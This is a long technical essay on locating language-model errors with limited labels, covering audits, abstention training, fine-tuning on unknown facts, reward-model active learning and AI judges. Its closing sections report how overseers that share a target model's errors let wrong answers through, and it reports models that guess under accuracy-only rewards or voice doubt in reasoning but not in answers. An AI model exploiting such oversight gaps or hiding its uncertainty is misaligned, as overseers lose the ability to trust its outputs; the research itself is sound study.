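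Much smaller audits can be useful when errors are common. In the invented pool, a random sample of 30 stable answers has a 96% chance of containing at least one error. A searcher who labels those 30 answers could learn that premise 2 is false and that checking only unstable answers will miss many errors.

Proving that errors are very rare takes many labels. To lower the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, an audit needs about 3,000 labels with no errors among them. An error rate of 1% may not be acceptable, since it could mean 10,000 wrong answers per million. The errors may also be concentrated in one subject. A model that is wrong about everything in a subject that makes up 0.5% of the pool has a 22% chance of passing an audit of 300 questions.

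The 1% limit holds only if the checker notices every error. If the checker overlooks half of them, 300 answers with no apparent errors show only that the error rate is below about 2%. The limit also applies only to the pool from which the questions came, and people may later ask the model quite different questions. If an audit finds errors and the developer trains the model to avoid them, the next audit needs new questions, because the old ones have been used in training.

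The same set of labels can serve both a search for errors and an audit of the overall error rate. With 300 labels, the searcher could check 200 unstable answers and then 100 random ones from everything left. This would find about 120 errors and estimate the overall error rate with a standard error of 2.4 points. Checking 300 random answers instead would lower the standard error to 1.9 points but find only 60 errors. Most people who want the errors themselves would accept the loss of precision. The 100 random checks would also find about ten stable errors, which a search by uncertainty could not have found.

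## Using located errors to teach a model when to abstain

A developer who has found some of a model's errors can use them to make the model decline similar questions. The aim is *selective answering*, in which the model answers only some questions. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the invented pool of 1,000 questions, a model that answers everything has 100% coverage and 20% risk. If it declines the 220 questions with unstable answers, coverage falls to 78% and risk to 10.3%, because 80 of the remaining 780 answers are wrong. The model also withholds 100 right answers.

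A threshold on stability can't lower the risk any further. All 780 stable answers have the same score, so a stricter threshold would exclude every one of them. To do better, the developer needs a second score that ranks the stable answers, such as disagreement between models, which Hamidieh and colleagues used.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. Answering pays if the chance of being right is above

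$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

$t$ is 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with 3 points, and 90% with 9 points. In the pool, unstable answers are right 45% of the time and stable ones 89.7% of the time, so with a penalty of 1 or 3 the model should answer only the stable questions. With a penalty of 9 it should answer nothing, because the 80 stable errors would lose 720 points and the 700 right answers would gain only 700.

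### Why models guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than an abstention. On such a test, the model in the invented pool would score 80% by answering everything and 70% by declining the unstable questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who optimize for these scores end up with models that guess.

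Developers train commercial models for many things at once, so it is hard to establish how much of those models' guessing this explains. But a controlled experiment supports the argument. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions people had typed into a search engine, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Right answers rose from 39% to 56%, and abstentions fell from 6% to zero.

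In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also tried a simple form of selective answering on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they were not. Each percentage of wrong answers below is the difference between two published scores.

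| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

GPT-5's risk fell from about 47% to 25%, while its coverage fell from about 93% to 56%. This is a large improvement for a method that requires only a second answer and a comparison. But about a third of the errors remained in the first three models, and two thirds in Claude, which was already declining about a third of the questions. More samples would probably catch some of the remaining errors, but not those where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

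The check lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do. When they did this, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

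Smaller models respond poorly to a stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that an answer was right. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is basing its decision to abstain on how likely it is to be right.

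### Setting a threshold from labels

The developer can compute a confidence score for each answer and withhold the answers that score too low, instead of relying on the model to apply a threshold. The developer then uses the labels to work out how often answers at each score are right. This leaves the model unchanged, and the developer can move the threshold later if errors come to matter more or less.

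The labeled questions have to be representative of those the model will face. Suppose a developer accepts a risk of up to 25%. In the invented pool, the model could answer everything, since its risk is 20%. But if the developer labels 50 unstable and 50 stable answers, about 32 of the 100 will be wrong. A developer who took 32% as the risk would withhold all the unstable answers and lose 100 right ones unnecessarily. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the pool corrects the estimate.

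Labelling only hard cases can also make a threshold too lenient, as happens with *conformal* methods. These set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. In one version, the developer collects $n$ wrong answers, ranks them from least to most confident, and sets the threshold at the confidence of the answer in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

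where the brackets mean rounding up. The model gives only answers with a higher confidence than this. A new wrong answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of getting through is at most $\alpha$. With 99 wrong answers and $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is the confidence of the 95th.

The guarantee fails if the 99 errors came from a search by uncertainty. They would all be unstable, so the threshold would lie among the unstable answers, and all 80 stable errors would get past it. At least 40% of the pool's errors would therefore get past, when the developer expected 5%.

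With 99 errors from a random sample, about 40 would be stable. The 95th error, in order of increasing stability, would be one of them. Since no answer can be more stable than that, the model would decline every question, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the model useless. Finding 99 errors at random would take about 500 labels. Weighted conformal methods can use an actively chosen sample instead, as long as the developer knows each question's chance of selection and none was zero. Even then, the guarantee holds on average over all questions and may not hold within a single subject.

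A threshold can also work less well when the questions change. Moon used labels to convert P(True), the model's estimate that its own answer is true, into a probability of being right, and withheld answers whose probability fell below a threshold. When the labels came from the test questions, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%. When the labels came from TriviaQA and the test used PopQA, whose questions cover both famous and obscure subjects, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%.

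### Training a model to say it doesn't know

The other way to use labels is to fine-tune the model to abstain without a separate score. In an early method, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

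The R-Tuning paper ranked each model's answers by confidence and calculated *average precision*, which is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. On MMLU subjects seen in training, LLaMA-13B scored 69% with R-Tuning and 52% with ordinary fine-tuning. But the gains weren't consistent, since on factual questions from unfamiliar domains, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75% with R-Tuning and 78% with ordinary fine-tuning.

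Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't require checking the model's answers. It samples ten answers to each question, adds "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers, and adds "I am sure" to the rest. This version generally had a higher average precision than the original, but it can train a model to say it is sure of its self-consistent errors. In the invented pool, the unsure half would contain all 220 unstable questions and 280 of the stable ones, so about 51 of the 80 stable errors would get the label "I am sure".

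Later versions of R-Tuning replace the answer with "I don't know", which may make the model abstain far too often. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on search-engine questions and tested it on ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. The original model got 82% of them right, while the trained model declined to answer 88% and got only 10% right.

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) fixed the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept their answers. When fewer questions kept their answers, the model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A training set built from located errors therefore also needs plenty of questions that the model answers correctly.

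### Noisy labels near the boundary

An and colleagues argue that one answer per question is an unreliable basis for training. A model may guess correctly, or know the answer and fail because of formatting. Such mistakes are most common near the boundary, so their method, GeoDe, leaves those questions out. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A probe learns to predict from the model's hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ whether each answer is right.
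2. For each of the other training questions, GeoDe computes the signed distance from the probe's dividing surface,

$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}+b}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights. It keeps only the quarter of the questions farthest from the surface on either side.
3. Questions on the "known" side keep their correct answers, and those on the other side get "I don't know". The model is then fine-tuned on them.

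The main score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the model answers questions it knows with how well it declines those it doesn't. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, GeoDe scored 77.6 and R-Tuning 75.0. When An and colleagues trained on the quarter of the questions *nearest* the surface, the score was 73.2, and with a quarter from the middle it was 74.6. Keeping too few questions also lowered the score, to 68.1 when they used only the farthest 6.25%.

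GeoDe can greatly reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B was right or wrong in a test where each question came with a text containing the answer. The probe can read the hidden state before or after the model answers. "Probe labels" means using the probe to sort the training questions but keeping those near the surface.

| Training | Right | Wrong |
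|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% |
| Probe labels, before answering | 67.3% | 13.0% |
| GeoDe, before answering | 51.5% | 9.2% |
| GeoDe, after answering | 55.8% | 9.2% |

The second version of GeoDe had the highest combined score, but it gave 11.5 points fewer right answers than the best probe-label version and only 3.8 points fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good. The test is demanding because its questions relied on reading, while the training questions relied on memory.

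### What this means for choosing questions

GeoDe's results pose a problem for active learning, because uncertainty sampling tends to pick the questions that GeoDe discards. A developer who selects only the most uncertain questions may end up with some of the worst examples for teaching abstention.

Training on the nearest questions, however, scored only 4.4 points below training on the farthest, and still well above telling the model to abstain when unsure, which scored 63.2. Some of that gap between near and far questions may also come from the probe's mistakes, because GeoDe takes its training targets from the probe, which is unreliable near its dividing surface (its AUROC is below 0.6 for the nearest tenth of the questions). A developer who pays to have answers checked would avoid those mistakes.

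Checking several answers to each question should help more. An and colleagues also tested a version of R-Tuning that samples ten answers and keeps a question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. It scored 76.2 on TriviaQA, between the two versions of GeoDe (77.6 and 75.6). Once the developer has paid for the correct answer to a question, grading ten samples against it costs little more than grading one.

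This rule discards only the questions that the model sometimes gets right, so it would keep many of the errors that uncertainty sampling finds. A model that gives ten different wrong dates for someone's birthday is highly uncertain, but the rule would keep the question because the model clearly doesn't know the date. The rule also keeps self-consistent errors, which make clean examples for teaching abstention once a committee or an outward search has found them. GeoDe's probe could classify some of those errors as "known", and training would then encourage the model to keep answering those questions.

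Discarded questions still help to set a threshold, and a test that left them out would make the model look better than it is. Neither An and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues chose their training questions by active learning with a small budget, so no experiment here directly compares the two approaches.

### Rewards that follow the boundary

Fine-tuning can change what a model gets right, so labels from before training may go out of date. KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, uses reinforcement learning and re-estimates the boundary between what the model gets right and wrong as training proceeds. The model produces a group of responses to each question, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely.

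An earlier method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues found that this can lead to an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions score above the group average. In one setting, the model soon declined every question. It then stopped learning because all its responses earned the same reward.

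KARL's reward depends on the whole group:

| Responses in the group | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is right | – | +1 | −1 |

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use this reward and the other half reward only right answers, which encourages the model to try. In the second, all the questions use KARL's reward, so that the remaining errors turn into abstentions. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 search-engine questions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on test questions from the same source:

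| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 59% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 43% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 44% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 25% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 28% |

KARL cut wrong answers by more than two thirds and slightly increased right ones, though the model trained only to be right gave 13.6 points more right answers. KARL scores better than TruthRL if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5 points, and worse if it is higher. On biomedical questions, which were in neither method's training data, KARL stayed ahead up to a penalty of about 3.4.

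KARL counts a question as within the boundary if even one response in the group is right. If a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly, a group of eight attempts has an 83% chance of including a right answer, and the model would then lose points for abstaining. KARL therefore pushes the model to answer such questions, which GeoDe leaves out of training. This makes sense if training can turn an occasional right answer into a reliable one, and the rise from 39% to 56% with the simpler reward suggests it often can. But if the model got its right answers by guessing, KARL will teach it to guess more.

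When a model makes a self-consistent error, every response in a group may be the same wrong answer. All then get −1, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from the question. It can learn to abstain only if it sometimes abstains already. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this. A developer who has already found some self-consistent errors could fine-tune the model to answer "I don't know" to those questions before starting reinforcement learning, although Gao and colleagues did not test this.

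### Questions with no right answer

Models should also decline questions that nobody could answer as asked. A search for factual errors will miss failures to do so if every question in its pool has a recorded answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. It grouped them into six kinds: questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing facts or unclear intent, and questions that depend on opinion or on events after the model's training.

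Models abstained well only on questions that nobody knows the answer to. They did badly on many of the others, and almost never abstained on one set of medical questions that left out necessary details. Making a model larger hardly helped, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with people on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not be real.

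Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the reasoning models declined a 24% smaller share of unanswerable questions on average. The drop also appeared in maths and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. When a maths problem lacked a number it needed, the reasoning model s1 sometimes invented one. Reasoning for longer made s1 more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and on one set of maths problems its abstention got worse.

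The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models recognize internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. The likely cause is training that rewards only right answers, the same incentive that removed abstentions in the Llama experiment. A prompt describing when to abstain improved results for both ordinary and reasoning models.

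Teaching a model to decline factual questions generalizes better to some kinds of unanswerable questions than to others. After GeoDe training, Qwen3-8B declined 94.5% of questions about invented entities but only 67.6% of questions with false premises. A developer who wants a model to decline questions with false premises or missing information will probably need to include such questions in the training set.

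Newer models still have these problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 robot instructions with images. The best model abstained on 39% of them. When an instruction could refer to several objects in the image, the models abstained only 2.6% of the time. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort led to fewer abstentions.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the right answer among the options. When the right answer was included, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing it with a wrong option raised the rates by only 5 percentage points on average. The largest increases were about 11 points, for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the other six models showed no statistically significant change. Abstention rates thus depended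 much more on the model than on whether the options included a right answer.

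## Using located errors to train the model and its overseers

A developer who knows which questions a model gets wrong can train it to answer them correctly instead of declining them. The same labels can also train an *overseer*, which is any reward model, monitor, critic or human reviewer that judges the target model's answers. The two uses require different questions because the target and its overseer make different mistakes.

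### The target's errors and the overseer's errors

Suppose that the overseer of the invented pool is the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The 1,000 answers then divide like this:

| | Overseer's verdict is right | Overseer's verdict is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target is right | 760 (accepted) | 40 (rejected) | 800 |
| Target is wrong | 120 (rejected) | 80 (accepted) | 200 |
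| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

A search for the target's errors is meant to find the 200 in the second row. The most valuable labels are on the 80 errors that the overseer accepts, because each one corrects both models and the error would otherwise reach the user. The overseer already rejects the other 120, so labelling them does little to improve it, although it may help the target. Labels on the 40 right answers that the overseer rejects would make it less strict, but a search for the target's errors isn't designed to find those answers.

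Suppose the overseer catches the target's 120 unstable errors but accepts its 80 stable ones. A search by the target's uncertainty could miss all 80, because labelling unstable answers finds only errors that the overseer can already catch. Searching by the overseer's uncertainty has a similar weakness, since an overseer can be sure of a wrong verdict.

### Fine-tuning on what the model doesn't know

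Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *KA2L*, used semantic entropy to choose questions for fine-tuning. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model a sample of questions several times each, and compute the semantic entropy of its answers.
2. Mark each question "known" if the entropy is below a threshold and "unknown" otherwise.
3. Train a classifier to predict these marks from the model's hidden state, so that the rest of the pool needs no repeated sampling.
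4. Pay for correct answers to the questions that the classifier marks as unknown, and fine-tune the model on them.

They choose the threshold $\tau$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i}\big(\text{SE}_i - \mathbf{1}[\text{SE}_i \geq \tau]\big)^2$$

where $Q$ is the set of sampled questions. They call this threshold dynamic, but each term is smallest when entropies above 0.5 count as 1 and those below count as 0. The result is therefore always close to 0.5 nats. With ten samples, a question counts as known if at least nine answers share a meaning, and a split of eight to two falls almost exactly on the line.

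KA2L doesn't consider whether answers are correct, so it classifies self-consistent errors as known and leaves them out of the training set. In the invented pool, the developer would pay for answers to the 220 unstable questions, 100 of which the model had already got right, and the 80 stable errors would remain.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). Fine-tuning on 5,000 unknown questions worked about as well as fine-tuning on those plus 5,000 known ones, so they conclude that KA2L halves the cost of annotation. That figure follows from their choice to make half of the larger set known questions. The saving would rise with the share of questions in the pool that the model can already answer.

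Their comparison with random selection is more informative. The table gives ROUGE-L (word-overlap) scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training questions | NQ-Open | MedMCQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random | 38.5 | 26.7 | 45.3 |
| 5,000 with the highest token entropy | 37.9 | 26.7 | 46.3 |
| 5,000 chosen for variety (Coreset) | 38.7 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
| 5,000 known | 32.6 | 23.4 | 43.2 |
| 5,000 unknown | 45.0 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
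| All 10,000 | 45.2 | 30.1 | 49.8 |

KA2L beat random selection by three to six points, while the older methods barely beat it. The entropy method was tested in a weak form, though, because it measured uncertainty only about the first token of the answer. The gains also varied between models. On TriviaQA, two Qwen models did equally well whether they were trained on known or unknown questions.

The NQ-Open scores rise almost in a straight line with the number of unknown questions in the training set: 32.6 with none, 38.5 with about 2,500, 45.0 with 5,000 and 58.8 with 10,000. Learning one fact rarely teaches a model an unrelated one, so a rise this steady would be easier to explain if the evaluation questions overlapped with the training questions or closely resembled them. In that case, the model would have learned the answers it was taught without necessarily getting better at answering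 new questions.

Yin and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn the hidden states of unknown questions into new questions. For example, a question about the player with the most Champions League titles became one about the team with the most trophies. Each new question needs its own checked answer. Adding 5,000 generated questions to 5,000 real ones generally helped on MedMCQA but lowered the scores of four of the nine models on TriviaQA.

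### When learning new facts damages old ones

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it forget facts it knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They first sorted the questions by what the model already knew, asking it each question with ten different prompts and comparing its answers with the correct one. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a question, this test counts the question as unknown, whereas KA2L counts it as known.

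They then trained the model on one category at a time and tested it on new questions:

| Training questions | Accuracy at best point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under every prompt | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Right under some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in some random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

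After long training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the well-known facts wrong. In mixed training sets, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every 10% of the set made up of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every 10% made up of known facts it had learned. The harm came late because the model learned unknown facts slowly. If training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts made almost no difference.

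These results don't necessarily contradict KA2L. Yin and colleagues trained for only three passes, and their scores average over all the evaluation questions, which could hide damage to facts the model already knew. Their "unknown" questions also include many that the model sometimes gets right, and these were the best training examples in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. This favors uncertainty sampling, which finds such questions easily. Questions the model never gets right are riskier to train on, and they include the self-consistent errors that other search methods are designed to find.

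Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the damage from growing with longer training. The model then answered 56% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, or about 34% of all the questions. When it had learned the real answers instead, it answered every question and got 39% right.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later studied which new facts do the most harm, in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth. When every training question about one attribute involved unknown facts, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew about that attribute fell by more than half, and even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage. When some questions about known facts for that attribute stayed in the training set, accuracy fell only gradually until the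 unknown ones dominated.

A training set of only located errors risks creating the second situation. The known questions that KA2L discards as redundant may help the model keep what it already knows. Dang and colleagues found that adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the original effect on newer Qwen and Llama models. In the smallest, accuracy on known facts left out of the training set peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned new facts. To prevent this, they trained with a combined loss:

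$$\text{total loss} = \text{answer loss} + \lambda \times \text{drift}$$

The answer loss falls as the model learns the training answers. The drift measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy made early in training, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the drift gets. With this method, called *self-distillation*, accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about two points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

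The damage depended on how closely the new facts resembled old ones. Facts about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made the model forget facts about real cities. Even a million facts about random strings of characters did almost no harm. Searching outward from known errors collects questions about similar subjects, so training on them without self-distillation could be especially risky.

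Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect on longer answers. They split the responses in a chatbot's training data into separate claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each one. They then fine-tuned it on versions with different shares of known claims and asked for biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported by evidence |
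|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The percentages cover only the biographies the model agreed to write, so part of the improvement comes from declining to write about obscure people. The model learned to decline more often even though all three training sets contained the same number of refusals. Unlike Gekhman and colleagues, Becker and colleagues did not find a steady effect, since training on a set in which half the claims were known was hardly better than training on a set in which none were.

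### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

Most of the recent work on active learning for overseers concerns reward models. A reward model scores responses, and developers train it on pairs of responses labelled to show which is better. The usual assumption is that if two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that people prefer the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

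If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, so the pair lies on the reward model's decision boundary. Uncertainty sampling would select such pairs for labeling first.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied active learning to preferences without a separate reward model. In each round, the model being trained writes two responses to each of many prompts, an acquisition score ranks the pairs, and only the top pairs get labels. One version, which *CoAct* (2026) used as a baseline, first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then picks the pairs with the least certain preference. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a similar two-stage method with random selection on equal budgets and found that the two-stage method had little advantage. A strong model's own responses may already provide such good training pairs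 that choosing among them adds little.

Results for reward models are also mixed. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of labels needed by 33% to 68% on two human preference datasets. Its method selects uncertain pairs across varied prompts, and the paper reports that earlier Bayesian methods had been disappointing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used its reward models to pick the best of eight responses, and the size of its gains depended on the method it was compared with.

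The broadest comparison comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote responses, and a set of small networks predicted each response's reward and how uncertain that prediction was. A selection method then chose two responses, and a large language model judged which was better. Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting pairs to fine-tune one model and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1:

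| Pair chosen for each prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses likely to be good (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparisons was no better than random selection for training the reward model and worse for fine-tuning. Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality helped with both.

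InfoMax and DeltaUCB can choose different pairs of responses. Suppose one pair has predicted rewards of 2 and 0, each plus or minus 1, and another has two predicted rewards of 1, each plus or minus 1.5. The probability that the first response is better ranges from 50% to 98% in the first pair and from 5% to 95% in the second. InfoMax picks the second pair because its range is wider, and DeltaUCB picks the first because its upper limit is higher.

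Melikidze and colleagues suggest that response pairs with a large quality gap give a less noisy training signal. When two responses are about equally good, the judge's choice between them is partly arbitrary, so uncertainty sampling selects the pairs with the least reliable labels. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full set chosen without active learning.

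Large-gap pairs may still be a poor way to correct an overseer's mistakes. If a reward model gives a convincing wrong answer a high score, a rule that relies on those scores will tend to select it as the better answer in a pair. The label corrects the mistake only if the judge recognizes that the answer is wrong.

### Labelling near a classifier's boundary

In 2025, Google Research reported a much larger reduction in training data for a different kind of overseer, a classifier that detects unsafe advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), outlines the method. A language model first gives every item in a large pool one of two provisional labels. The system then clusters the items, finds where the two labels overlap, and sends those confusing cases to human experts. Developers fine-tune the model on the experts' labels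 and repeat the process.

They track progress with *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the labels agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when unsafe content is rare. If experts reject 1% of advertisements, a classifier that accepts every advertisement agrees with the experts 99% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

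According to PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, the method cut the training set from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500 and improved agreement with experts by up to 65%. These figures imply a reduction of at least 200 times, far below the 10,000 times in the headline.

The process also depends on careful expert labels, so choosing the right examples may explain only part of the gain. To separate the two effects, the same experts would have to label a random sample of the same size. Their skill may also explain why labelling near the boundary worked here but not for reward models. A specialist who knows the advertising rules can settle a case that confuses a classifier, while a choice between two equally good responses may have no right answer.

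This search misses the same kind of error as the others. If the language model labels a whole cluster of unsafe advertisements "safe", the search finds no overlap, and the experts never see those advertisements.

### Judges that share the target's errors

In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a language model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of resemblance, CAPA, has the same form as kappa:

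$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

In this formula, $D$ is a set of multiple-choice questions, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ accounts for the models' accuracy, because two accurate models often agree just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would choose the same option about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.28.

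Nine models judged other models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. Each judge tended to accept more answers from models that resembled it. The correlation between resemblance and the judge's score was between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for the answering model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

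A developer therefore can't remove this bias just by keeping a model from judging its own answers. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which agrees with the evidence from committees. These correlations don't prove that similarity between models causes the favourable verdicts, but shared errors would produce this pattern, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the target would tend to accept the wrong answer.

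A model can improve by training on another model's imperfect labels when the two models differ. Goel and colleagues used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to label training data for models with 7 to 9 billion. Across 15 language tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 86.3% when they trained on correct labels. The larger models avoided many of the smaller models' mistakes. After training on the smaller models' labels, they correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the smaller models got wrong but that larger models trained on correct labels could answer. The gains were smaller where the two models' errors were more alike.

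If the AI overseer in the invented pool supplied the labels, it would mark 160 answers as wrong, including 40 that are right, and 840 as right, including 80 that are wrong. A search that selects the answers the overseer rejects would never select those 80. If a different method selected one, the overseer would still label it as right, and training on that label would teach both the target and any new overseer to repeat the mistake.

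More labels from the same judge can't correct this. A judge that resembles the target less may catch some of the shared errors, but finding the rest requires human labels on answers the AI judge accepts. In the invented pool, a person who checked 100 of those answers at random would find nine or ten errors. Checking 100 of the rejected answers would reveal about 25 that the judge was wrong to reject, but none of the errors it missed.
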